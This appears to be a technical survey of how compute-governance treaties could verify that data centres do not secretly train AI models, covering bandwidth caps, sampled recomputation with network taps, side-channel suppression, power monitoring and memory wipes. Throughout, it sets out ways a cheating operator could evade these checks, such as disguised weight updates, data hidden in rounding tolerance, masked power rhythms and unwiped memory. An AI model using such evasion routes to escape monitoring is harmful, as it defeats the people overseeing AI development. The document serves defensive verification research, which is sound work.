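SparseLoCo also makes each exchange smaller. It divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This reduces a block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Each group adds what it did not send to its next update, so that information is delayed rather than lost.

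The largest published test of this method is a model with 72 billion weights, described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Participants trained it over ordinary internet connections, exchanging updates every 30 steps. They could join and leave at will, and earned rewards for the computing power they contributed. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, compared with 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6 against Llama's 84.3. The comparison is loose, because the two projects used different data and Llama 2 dates from 2023. Still, the method works at this size, and communication hardly slowed the training. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing.

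At four bytes per weight, an update to a model with a trillion weights is 4 terabytes. These settings would compress it by a factor of 146, to about 27 gigabytes, which would take about 46 minutes to send under a cap of 10 megabytes a second. If each step takes ten seconds, the 30 steps between updates take 5 minutes, so training would be about ten times slower.

In general, if the racks compute for a time *T* between exchanges, the compressed update has size *U* and the cap is *b*, training slows by this factor:

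1 + *U*/(*bT*)

The next table applies the formula to the same 27-gigabyte update. Its last column assumes that 500 steps between exchanges would work as well as 30, which nobody has shown for a model of this size.

| Cap per rack | Slowdown, exchange every 30 steps | Slowdown, exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 125 MB/s | 1.7 | About 1 |
| 10 MB/s | 10 | 1.5 |
| 1 MB/s | 90 | 6.5 |
| 100 KB/s | 900 | 56 |

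A cap of 1 megabyte a second would work fairly well against the best method that researchers have demonstrated at scale. If 500 steps worked equally well, a verifier who wanted a hundredfold slowdown would need a cap of about 55 kilobytes a second, but a busy rack needs many times that for its customers' text.

These estimates of the slowdown could be far too low. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, only half of what the MIRI draft treaty would allow. It also used only about 20 copies of the model, whereas a large data centre would need thousands. Averaging works less well as the number of copies grows, because copies that have learned from different data pull the model in different directions. In Rahman's simulations this is usually the largest source of waste, and in the worst cases it leaves only 15 per cent of the computation useful. But Rahman's formulas are based on experiments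 with at most 16 copies and 16 billion weights, so nobody really knows how well averaging would work with thousands of copies.

The estimate also covers only the time spent sending updates. In Covenant-72B, each participant downloaded the updates of all the others. If 20 racks did this under a cap of 10 megabytes a second, each exchange would take over 14 hours. A machine outside the cap could shorten this by combining the updates and sending back a single file, so the verifier should make sure the cap covers storage and management servers as well as racks.

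In the four-chip test, Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran DiLoCo with 500 steps between exchanges, which reduced the traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The traffic still came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second and set off their alarm at once. A hard cap of 1 megabyte a second would have spread it over 28 hours, whereas the ordinary run, at around 2 gigabytes a second, moved its 10 terabytes in about an hour and a half. They used a simple version of the method without strong compression, and they do not know whether a dangerous training run could succeed with substantially less traffic.

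Rahman's simulator suggests that hardware costs rise steeply when the links between sites slow to around 1 megabyte a second. It calculates the cheapest hardware that could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations when each site has no more than 16 H100s' worth of chips. That hardware costs $13 million with links of 125 megabytes a second, $31 million at 12.5 and $2.8 billion at 1.25. Rahman still considers bandwidth caps ineffective, because the paper is about secret clusters on ordinary internet connections and no government could ration everyone's broadband. Inspectors in a declared data centre have an easier job, because they can see and seal every cable.

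Research in this area is moving quickly. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) presents a version that, according to Rahman, keeps running when some hardware fails and can mix different chips in one run. *DistP* (2026), published in November, cites at least four other methods presented at major conferences this year. A cap fixed in the treaty text would soon be out of date. It would be better to let a technical body lower the cap as methods improve, as long as it leaves enough room for customers' text.

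### Models too large for one rack

DiLoCo and similar training methods assume that each group of chips can hold a complete copy of the model. Training takes several times as much memory as inference, because the chips must also store the corrections and other working data. A verifier can therefore make such training harder by keeping each isolated group of chips small.

Lucid's design relies on the need to send data between racks when training a very large model. A 72-chip rack has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, enough to run a model with 6 trillion weights. Training a model ten times larger would need at least 480 terabytes, the memory of 36 racks. The developer would have to put a few of the model's layers on each rack, and the racks would have to send each other intermediate results for every token.

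In one of Scher and Thiergart's examples, each token takes 5,000 two-byte numbers, or 10 kilobytes, so a cable capped at 125 kilobytes a second would carry 12.5 tokens a second. Even if compression improved this a hundredfold, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training of Llama. Lucid would add a router that sends each request to a random rack, so that a rack could not easily reach the one holding the next layers. Lucid estimates that training the larger model would take at least 350 times as long, and probably 1,000 to 10,000 times.

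These numbers call for some caution because an AI model wrote the analysis behind them and nobody has yet attacked a working version of the design. According to the analysis, the slowdown could fall to about 25 times if the data centre's owner decided which racks were behind which router, so auditors would have to assign racks to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly.

More fundamentally, Lucid's cap does almost nothing against smaller models. If training takes at least 8 bytes of memory per weight, as Lucid assumes, one rack could train a model with up to about 1.7 trillion weights. The previous table shows that at 125 megabytes a second, many racks could work on such a model together with little delay. Lucid says the design is meant to stop models larger than today's. A government worried about what developers could do with models of today's size would need a much lower cap.

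A cap on the cables leaving a rack does not affect training inside it. A hundred H100s running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed would take about nine months to reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the MIRI draft. This is too slow for a frontier model but enough for many small experiments.

### Reinforcement learning

The calculations above concern pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning consists mostly of inference, and its traffic over the cable looks like inference traffic. A rollout of 50,000 tokens takes up about 100 kilobytes, which can be sent out in one second even under the strictest cap.

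The model keeps changing, so the racks that generate rollouts also need new weights from time to time. These come from the site where the developer calculates the updates, which may be small and hidden. If the verifier relies on bandwidth alone, the cap on *incoming* data has to be low enough that new weights arrive too late to be useful.

How late is too late? The essay notes that developers now refresh their models every few minutes, but it argues that a delay of several hours would do little harm, partly because rollouts are becoming longer anyway. Suppose that the verifier has to prevent even one refresh a day. The necessary cap then depends on how much data a refresh requires:

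| Size of a refresh | Incoming cap that makes it take over a day |
|---|---|
| 1 TB (every weight of a trillion-weight model) | 12 MB/s |
| 100 GB | 1.2 MB/s |
| 3 GB | 35 KB/s |

A cap of 10 megabytes a second is just low enough for the first row. It is slightly below what a busy rack needs for text in the second row, and far below in the third. Refreshes of about 3 gigabytes are plausible, according to the essay, because developers can divide some models into nearly independent parts and put each on a different rack. Some training methods also change only a small fraction of a model's weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin name these methods and reinforcement learning as the main gaps in their tests.

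Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that if most of the cost of training shifted to generating data with existing models, a cap on connections between chips might not slow training much. Rahman also thinks reinforcement learning is easier to spread over slow links than pretraining.

A cap would still have some value. Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, so a cap that blocked large-scale pretraining would limit developers to the base models they already had, though they might improve those models a great deal.

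*Plan A* proposes starting to build the equipment now. It lists the capacity to convert data centres to inference only among its suggestions for further work, and notes that parts of it are in progress. The essay would have verifiers combine limits on communication with at least one other measure: recomputing samples of the output so that almost nothing undeclared can leave a rack, wiping the racks' memory before new weights finish arriving, or accounting for nearly all the work that the chips do.

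## Recomputing a sample of what servers produce

A bandwidth cap limits how much data leaves a rack but not what that data contains. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack can send 864 gigabytes a day, and a verifier who only counts bytes cannot tell customers' answers from disguised weight updates. Recomputation checks the content by rerunning the model that the prover declared. A rerun would expose a disguised weight update, because that model would not have produced it.

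Running everything twice would double the computing needed for inference, so the verifier rechecks only a small random sample. The prover doesn't want a rival to read its customers' prompts or copy its model. Most of the design work in this area goes into protecting those secrets.

### One check from start to finish

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) follows a single request through a complete system. Suppose a customer asks a company's model to summarise a contract.

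1. Before the request arrives, the prover has declared which model and software its racks run.
2. The prompt enters the rack over a frontend cable and the answer leaves over the same cable. A network tap copies all the traffic and turns each group of packets into a short fingerprint called a hash.
3. The tap sends the hashes, and nothing else, to the verifier. The prover receives them too, and calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap is not sending anything extra.
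4. The prover stores the original traffic, with an index of which hashes belong to which prompt and answer.
5. Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. One of them belongs to the contract summary.
6. The prover loads the prompt, the answer and the technical settings into a verification server, an isolated computer inside the prover's own data centre.
7. The server confirms that the text matches the hash, runs the declared model on the prompt, and compares the result with the stored answer. It can also check that the model is on an approved list.
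8. If everything matches, the verifier learns only that this sample passed.

The prover fails the check if it cannot produce the text or if the text does not match the hash. If the text matches but the rerun gives a different answer, the two sides would have to investigate, because the cause could be a lie about the model or a technical fault.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing one comma changes the whole string. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to find a second file with the same hash. A prover can therefore give the verifier a file's hash without revealing the file, and can't swap the file for another later. Cryptographers call this a commitment.

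A verifier could work out a very short message from its hash by guessing. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and look up the matches. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that one specialised chip could guess meaningful sequences of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets together prevents this. Much larger groups are inconvenient because a verifier who picks one hash has to recompute everything it covers.

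If the prover also has to keep a year of traffic records, the verifier can recheck old samples with better software, so a cheat has to worry about detection methods developed later.

### Taps, storage and gateways

The simplest tap for a fibre-optic cable is a piece of fused glass that diverts some of the light into a second fibre. It contains no electronics that either side could tamper with, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope. The device that calculates the hashes contains electronics, but it performs one fixed task and needs no software. The operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange already uses 60 devices to tap, timestamp and record trading traffic.

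Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the frontend links between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01 per cent to its cost. Taps on the much faster backend links would add between 0.2 and 1.5 per cent, and would probably have to sample the traffic instead of recording all of it. In principle the frontend taps are enough, since all instructions and results must cross those links. Backend taps would provide a second check by recording gradient exchanges directly.

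Storage is also affordable. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 chips that each write 2,000 tokens a second, and a wasteful format that uses about 200 bytes to send each token. A year of this traffic would take up 1.26 million terabytes, and the hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million. At $40,000 a chip, that is well under 1 per cent of the price of the chips. Compression could reduce the volume of data by several orders of magnitude.

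Recording the content of packets is not quite sufficient, because signals can also be carried by header fields, which the sender can fill in more or less freely, and by the gaps between packets. The design by Cankaya and colleagues therefore includes a gateway that overwrites these fields and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Some of the new values must be random, and neither side should choose them. Each side's device therefore commits to a random number before both numbers are revealed, and the gateway combines the two.

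The gateway does not exist yet. Cankaya and colleagues have a software simulation that handles about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre often runs at 100 gigabits a second. They argue that other engineers have already built versions of the main components that run at full speed, and they expect a small team could assemble a demonstration device in a few months.

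### How many samples are enough

Suppose that the verifier rechecks each computation with probability *q*, and that *k* of the prover's declarations are false. The chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

The table uses a recheck rate of one in 1,000 and assumes that a recheck always exposes a false declaration.

| False declarations | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
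| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The prover cannot steer around the sample, because the verifier chooses it after the prover has committed to everything.

A few false answers would probably go unnoticed, but training would require far more. An answer of 1,000 tokens holds about 2 kilobytes, so 3,000 false answers could carry 6 megabytes. To move 3 gigabytes, the smallest model refresh considered earlier for reinforcement learning, a cheat would need about 1.4 million false answers. If the verifier rechecked one answer in 1,000, it would recheck about 1,400 of the false ones. Even if it rechecked only one in a million, it would have a 75 per cent chance of catching at least one.

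A verifier might instead fix the total number of checks. Cankaya shows that 3,000 random checks without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.1 per cent of all computations are false, whatever the size of the data centre. But Cankaya's example fleet of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day, so nearly 17 million answers a day could still be false. To limit the amount of smuggled data, a verifier has to recheck a fixed fraction of the work, so the number of checks must grow with the fleet.

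The odds also favour the verifier because a state secretly breaking a treaty has to escape detection every time, whereas a thief hacking into a bank can fail a hundred times and needs to succeed only once. Even an imperfect check therefore deters the state if the penalty is large. Cankaya's system relies on this and combines several imperfect checks.

Innocent failures could weaken the deterrent. At a sampling rate of one in 1,000, the example fleet would undergo 17 million rechecks a day. If faulty chips or software bugs caused one recheck in a million to fail, investigators would have 17 innocent failures a day to explain. A cheat could pass off violations as innocent failures, while a verifier who treated every failure as a violation would soon wreck the treaty. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for common faults beforehand and to agree on the steps of an investigation, including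 how much more the prover must reveal at each step.

### Why honest reruns differ

Rerunning a model on the same prompt often gives a different answer even when nobody has cheated. Computers round numbers, and the result depends on the order in which they add them. For example, a computer that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it first adds 0.4 to 0.4 and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

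In an AI chip, the order of addition depends partly on how many customers' requests the chip is handling. When two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on different text. Researchers at Thinking Machines, an American AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times through a large Qwen model with deliberate randomness switched off and got 80 different answers.

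A verifier who insisted on an exact match would constantly accuse honest provers, but accepting small differences leaves some room for hidden data.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found a way to keep that room small. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce them. The verifier feeds the recorded answer into its own copy of the model and calculates, for each position, which token it would have picked after the recorded text up to that point. An early difference therefore does not spoil the rest of the comparison. The score for each token is:

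total for the verifier's choice − total for the recorded token

Suppose the verifier's model gives "contract" a total of 12.31 and "agreement" 12.30. If the recorded answer has "agreement", the score is 0.01, which looks like a rounding error. If the recorded token had a total of 7, the score would be 5.31, and rounding would be a poor explanation. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold. It sets this threshold beforehand, using runs on hardware it trusts.

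In the experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. Where they differed, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether the scores would expose changes to the model. In one test, they stored each weight in 4 bits, which makes a model cheaper to run and slightly less accurate. With 300 tokens of output, an altered sample scored worse than an honest one in more than 99.9 per cent of comparisons. For a small Llama model, a few thousand tokens were enough to reveal a wrong seed or a slightly higher setting for randomness. With a larger Qwen model, the change in randomness was harder to detect if the prover might honestly be using either of two types of chip, because the verifier then had to tolerate the rounding errors of both.

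These reruns take little computing time, since a chip can read a finished answer three to five times faster than it can write one. Karvonen and colleagues also tested having the prover record a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. This method can detect 4-bit weights from only two tokens, but it is less suitable for a treaty on its own because it shows only that the model would produce those calculations when reading the text. A prover could get the same result with text the model never wrote.

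Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cheat could hide about 0.1 bits of data per token in the remaining differences, or roughly half a per cent of what a token can carry. At full speed, 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. A single rack of 72 chips could leak only 1.8 kilobytes a second, and would need almost six months to send one of the 27-gigabyte compressed updates described earlier. A check with this tolerance is therefore a poor defence against one secretly trained model leaving the data centre, but quite a good one against training spread over thousands of racks. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for a limit about 50 times lower, with leakage below 0.01 per cent.

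### Making reruns exact

Developers can make the rerun match to the last bit, on a given type of chip, by writing software that always adds numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines reports that this reduces performance by about 5 per cent, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes the reduction for its own models as minimal. At $40,000 each, 5 per cent of 100,000 H100s is worth $200 million. If the Thinking Machines figure is typical, exact software would cost far more than the taps and the storage.

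Cankaya thinks provers could avoid most of this overhead by keeping better records. To repeat a calculation exactly, a verifier needs to know the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how the operator split the model across chips, and how many requests each chip was processing at once. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step. Cankaya has demonstrated this approach with a 4-billion-weight Qwen model.

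With such records, the verifier may not need the same type of chip as the prover. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes *Hawkeye*, a program that exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. China could use its own computers to recheck work done on American chips. This is slower, but tolerable if the verifier rechecks only a sample. If a rerun takes ten times as much computation as the original, rechecking one computation in 1,000 adds 1 per cent to the total.

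The same methods can check training that an agreement permits. *ReplayAudit* covers fine-tuning. The developer seals records of the run, and the auditor replays selected stretches of it. In this version the developer has to show the auditor the model's state, which a rival government would refuse to do unless the replay took place on a protected server.

### Who trusts the verification server?

The verification server holds prompts, answers, weights and code, so the prover will worry that it leaks them if the verifier built it. If the prover built it, the verifier will worry that it always reports a match.

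A chip that both sides trusted would solve this, but nobody knows how to make one. Nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An attacker can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any components, and even an electron microscope may not reveal the change. There are three main ways to manage without a shared chip.

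| Arrangement | What the verifier can confirm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A server that the verifier trusts | Which program ran, and with which weights | The prover's secrets might leak |
| A server that the prover trusts, with limits on each task | That each task was small and self-contained | The verifier learns little about what the task was |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a committed model gave the recorded output | A proof takes vastly more computation than the task itself |

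#### A server that the verifier trusts

The verifier learns the most from its own server, because it can be sure which program that server runs. The prover protects itself by controlling everything that leaves. The server stays in the prover's building, challenges reach it over a one-way link, and the prover sees a copy of every bit the server sends out.

Cankaya's version uses at least three computers, including one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All receive the same data, and no verdict leaves the room unless they agree. A corrupt computer can't add a secret message to the verdict, because the others wouldn't produce the same message. At most it can disagree on purpose, which reveals one bit each time, so the two sides would limit the number of disagreements allowed.

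Each party may also need fast AI chips that it does not fully trust. Cankaya would give these chips only the inputs and have a small, simple device compare their result with the recorded answer. A corrupt chip could then match the recorded answer only by doing the calculation properly.

If some leakage remains, it may be slow enough to protect a large model but not a short secret. At 1 kilobit a second, a 1-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a 3,000-character description of a new training method would take 24 seconds.

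#### A server that the prover trusts

If the prover owns the server, its secrets stay on its own equipment, but the verifier has to learn something useful without seeing the program. Reuter and colleagues propose a way to do this in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026). They call a workload compartmentalized if it can be split into separate tasks, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computation, and all the tasks start from the same frozen copy of the weights and code. Inference naturally has this property. They argue that frontier training cannot have it, even if the developer designs the training method to pass the test.

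A prompt of a million tokens takes up roughly 2 megabytes. A training run on a trillion tokens has a million times as much input, so it cannot be a single task. The developer could split it into small steps, but each step has to continue from the state in which the previous one left the model. For a model the size of Kimi K3, a large Chinese system, that state takes up roughly 10 to 20 terabytes, which is 5 to 10 million times more than the prompt. Compression would narrow the gap, but closing it would require shrinking the state by a factor of millions.

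This arrangement looks promising for an agreement that only bans training. It is less useful for rules about what a model does, because a model helping to design a weapon also works in small, separate tasks. The agreement would presumably also have to limit how often the prover may replace the frozen copy, or training could continue through the replacements.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that shows a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A prover could show that a model it had committed to gave a certain output, without revealing the model. The verifier could check the certificate on its own computer, so neither side would need to trust the other's hardware.

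However, producing the certificate takes a lot of computation. The 2024 system *zkLLM* took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight Llama model over about 2,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues count one such pass for every token the model writes, so proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days. Cankaya counts one pass over the finished answer, which takes 13 minutes. On Cankaya's count, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 answers a day. A day without failures would give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.028 per cent of requests were false. That limit would still allow almost 5 million false requests a day, which could carry around 10 gigabytes if each held 1,000 tokens of disguised data.

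The method that takes less computation also proves something slightly different. Chips use different software to read text than to write it, so the rounding errors differ, and a proof about reading does not match the original calculation to the last bit.

In a small 2026 test with tiny models, proving one exact token-generation step took over a million times as long as running it. The experimenter suggested that sampling might still make such proofs practical. With 0.1 per cent of a data centre's compute, the prover could prove one token in a billion, so a cheat could expect to get away with about a billion false tokens. These could leak tens of terabytes, rather than the few gigabytes the experimenter first estimated, because each step also produces intermediate results that the model needs for later tokens. For a model like Kimi K3, these come to about 30 kilobytes per token, while the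 token itself takes 2 bytes.

The experimenter still considers this acceptable. It might be if thousands of racks had to share the 30 terabytes, since 3,000 racks would get 10 gigabytes each, less than one compressed update. But 30 terabytes would also hold 30 complete models with a trillion weights each. Some specialists think the true overhead is much higher still, because the proof must cover every earlier token in the conversation. The experimenter disputes this. Proof systems have also had bugs that let false statements through.

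In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) reject the common view that zero-knowledge proofs are impractical at the largest scale. Cankaya would start with the three computers and adopt the proofs later if they become efficient enough.

### A correct rerun can still be training

A verifier can repeat training too. If a program reads a million documents, adjusts a model and outputs the new weights, running it again on the same documents with the same order of arithmetic produces the same weights. A matching rerun shows that the prover described the program truthfully, but not what kind of program it was.

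A verifier who can read the code could try to judge this, but a developer can disguise code, and future training methods may look unfamiliar. Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science, also rules out a general procedure that always classifies programs correctly by what they do. The limits in the compartmentalization proposal avoid the question because they apply no matter what a program does. Plan A avoids it with a list of approved models and inference software, so the verifier only has to confirm that the program is on the list. But operators, who change their software frequently to make it faster, would need approval for each change.

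A list of approved models would help limit reinforcement learning, which bandwidth caps handle badly. If a developer loaded new weights onto the servers, the reruns would reveal that the approved model could not have produced the resulting rollouts. Rollouts from the approved model would pass, and a hidden site could still train on them. But the approved model would never improve, so its rollouts would probably become less useful as the hidden model surpassed it.

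Reruns also account only for what leaves a rack, so the chips could do secret work between declared tasks and keep the results in memory. Cankaya and colleagues accept that frontend taps do not directly prevent this, and aim to stop the results from getting out. They leave to future work the problem of data that might be hidden in customers' prompts, so a cap on incoming traffic would still be useful.

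### Blocking the ways around the tap

All of this assumes that the tapped cable is the only way out of the rack. But racks also have power lines and cooling pipes, they stand on a floor, and they give off radio waves. A prover who owns the building might hide a transmitter in any of these places. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys such routes, known as side channels. It proposes to make them very slow, which is much cheaper than closing them completely. The maximum speed of a channel follows from a standard formula:

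*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

Here *C* is the number of bits per second, *B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and *S*/*N* is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. To limit a radio band 1 gigahertz wide to 1 kilobit a second, the verifier must make the noise about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal. Metal walls and filters weaken the signal, and jammers add noise. Sensors and surprise inspections force a cheat to use weak transmitters, which are easy to drown out.

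The example design puts eight racks in a sheet-metal enclosure with a jammer, a radio receiver and filters on the power cables. The cooling water falls through open air into a transparent tank, so there is no unbroken column of water to carry sound or electricity. A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if someone drills up from a tunnel.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks worth $32 million, or 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the racks' value. The total leak should be a few kilobits a second. At 5 kilobits a second, even a modest model with 70 billion weights would take more than three years to leak.

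The estimate leaves out guards and the more destructive inspections. Taking ten racks apart to look for hidden devices could ruin $40 million of hardware each time. The figures come from three weeks of research, and the design still needs a prototype and a serious attempt to break it.

The verification server needs stricter protection than the racks, because the verifier's own devices handle secrets there and a few leaked bits might matter. But it may be as small as three racks, so guards can watch it much more closely than they could a whole data centre.

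### The first pilots

Two companies are testing parts of this on real hardware. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the checks, has the final say over Lucid's test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo's 2026 description of the two projects gave no detection rates for either. For now, the best evidence for recomputation comes from separate experiments on its components.

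Amodo also works on checks based on electrical measurements, which could detect training without revealing prompts or weights. In November 2026, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reported readings from an H200 that Amodo had fitted with current sensors to check whether the current matches the declared work.

A single power meter for a whole data centre might be enough to detect training. In ordinary training, thousands of chips calculate and exchange updates in step, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed software that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, using a meter that takes two readings a second, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. They also tried eight ways an operator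 might hide the rhythm. Only one worked, and it hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the software still detected at least 87 per cent of these runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise also made training take about two to four times as much compute to reach the same result.

These results come from simulated power data, and operators may find better disguises. One researcher had an AI model train a small network so that the chip's power use traced the outline of a reclining man. The outline was imperfect and involved only one chip, but it suggests that power readings would work better alongside recomputation than in place of it.

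## Memory wipes and accounting for all the work a server does

Bandwidth caps and recomputation cover only the data that passes through a rack's cables. A prover could answer customers correctly while running a secret model on the same chips, and slowly leak the results through the small errors that recomputation has to tolerate. A verifier can make this harder by having the memory erased regularly, or by checking that the declared work leaves little capacity for anything else.

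### How a memory wipe works

A verifier can't just ask the prover to delete everything, because the prover could keep a copy. The prover instead has to fill the memory with something harmless and show that it is there:

1. The rack stops serving customers, and the verifier sends it a short random number, called a seed.
2. The rack runs an agreed calculation that expands the seed into a huge amount of filler data, and writes this over everything in its memory.
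3. The verifier asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and sets a deadline for each answer.
4. The verifier works out the right answers from the same seed and compares them.
5. The rack loads an approved model over a fast link. The bandwidth cap doesn't apply to this file, because the verifier can check it against a list.

The filler has to be slow to calculate. Otherwise the prover could keep a secret model in memory and recreate the missing filler whenever the verifier asked for it. The deadline allows enough time to read the requested filler from memory but not to recalculate it.

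A wipe also has to be nearly complete. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, or 19,200 gigabytes in total. A hidden model of 1 gigabyte would take up about 0.005 per cent of that, so the verifier has to account for 99.995 per cent. Random sampling can do this fairly easily. Each query has a 1 in 19,200 chance of landing on the missing filler, so about 58,000 queries give a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit. At 32 bytes each, the answers total less than 2 megabytes.

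It is harder to know how much memory there is and to overwrite all of it. The wiping program itself has to be stored somewhere, and some memory is visible only to the chips' firmware. The essay cites uncertainty about this hidden memory as one reason to doubt wipes.

### How often to wipe

Wipes work best with a bandwidth cap. The low-communication training methods described earlier send small updates, but each rack adds them to its own copy of the model, and after many rounds nearly every weight has changed. A wipe destroys that copy. To continue training, the rack would have to receive all the accumulated changes again, which could total 1 terabyte for a model with a trillion weights. Sending that at 10 megabytes a second takes 28 hours, so a daily wipe would stop such training unless developers found a way to compress the changes.

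Reinforcement learning needs more frequent wipes because a model refresh may be as small as 3 gigabytes. The table shows how much undeclared data could enter a rack between wipes.

| Cap on incoming data | Wipe every 5 minutes | Every 4 hours | Every 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 KB/s | 30 MB | 1.4 GB | 8.6 GB |
| 1 MB/s | 300 MB | 14 GB | 86 GB |
| 10 MB/s | 3 GB | 144 GB | 864 GB |

Under the strictest cap, a wipe every four hours is enough to keep out a 3-gigabyte refresh. But a busy rack probably needs a cap of 1 to 10 megabytes a second. The refresh would arrive in 50 minutes at 1 megabyte a second and in 5 minutes at 10, so the verifier would have to wipe the rack more often than that.

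### Amodo's first test

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes experiments by Amodo on a tray of Nvidia H200s and on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer.

The first obstacle was the operating system, which normally controls where a program's data goes and may move it to disk without notifying the program. A program that takes memory the system needs will crash the machine. Amodo therefore built the wiping program into a stripped-down version of Linux, which the Raspberry Pi loaded over the network. The program overwrote more than 1,900 megabytes of the Pi's 2 gigabytes of memory, and all of an attached disk.

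Amodo used a chain of hashes to make the filler slow to recreate. The program calculates the value for each location from several earlier values, so a cheat who discards one has to recalculate many others to get it back. Values near the start of the chain are too easy to recalculate, so the program discards them after using them to calculate later ones. To fill 130 gigabytes, the rack keeps 4.4 billion values and the program computes about 9 trillion hashes in total, which would take the server's main processor 61 hours.

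Amodo reduced this time by dividing the memory into chunks, each with a shorter chain. A chain only has to be long enough that a cheat can't rebuild a missing value before the deadline. Amodo assumed a deadline of 1 millisecond, in which the processor can calculate 40,900 hashes, and chose chains in which rebuilding a value takes at least 65,536 hashes. The wipe would take about 43 minutes when scaled up to one tray of a GB200, a newer Nvidia system. This figure comes from a corrected analysis, because Amodo's original analysis left out part of the security requirement.

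The 43-minute estimate does not include disks. Amodo's test disk was advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes a second, but it slowed to between 70 and 180 after about 12 gigabytes. Filling its 1 terabyte took an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system would take about 24 hours. Both figures are extrapolations, and the 24-hour one is based on a single slow disk.

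It is also unclear how much would be left unwiped. One reader of the results estimated more than 100 terabytes per rack, apparently because of the disks, but was not sure they had read the results correctly. samdorey expects a minimal version of Linux to cut the unwipeable part to less than 1 gigabyte. If that figure is per tray, an 18-tray rack could still have room to hide several 3-gigabyte refreshes.

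### Faster wipes, and ways to cheat them

Keeping disks out of the racks would be the simplest improvement, and would bring the wipe down to about 43 minutes. Operators would store their files on separate machines and load them through the monitored cables. If the disks have to stay, writing to them all at once would shorten the wipe. Fifteen 1-terabyte disks like the one Amodo tested would then take an hour and a half.

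Even a 43-minute wipe is too long to run frequently. A rack wiped after every four hours of work would lose 15 per cent of its time, and one wiped after every five minutes of work would lose 90 per cent.

The verifier could instead send the filler from its own server. Truly random data can't be recalculated, so the rack wouldn't need to compute any hashes. According to samdorey, filling the 500 terabytes in a full rack, including disks, would take two to three hours over an ordinary 400-gigabit link. If technicians reused the backend cables, they could fill a diskless rack within minutes, as long as the verifier's server could supply data that fast. Another option is to cut the power, because ordinary memory soon loses its contents without it. Inspectors would have to make sure the rack had no disks or batteries and stayed off long enough.

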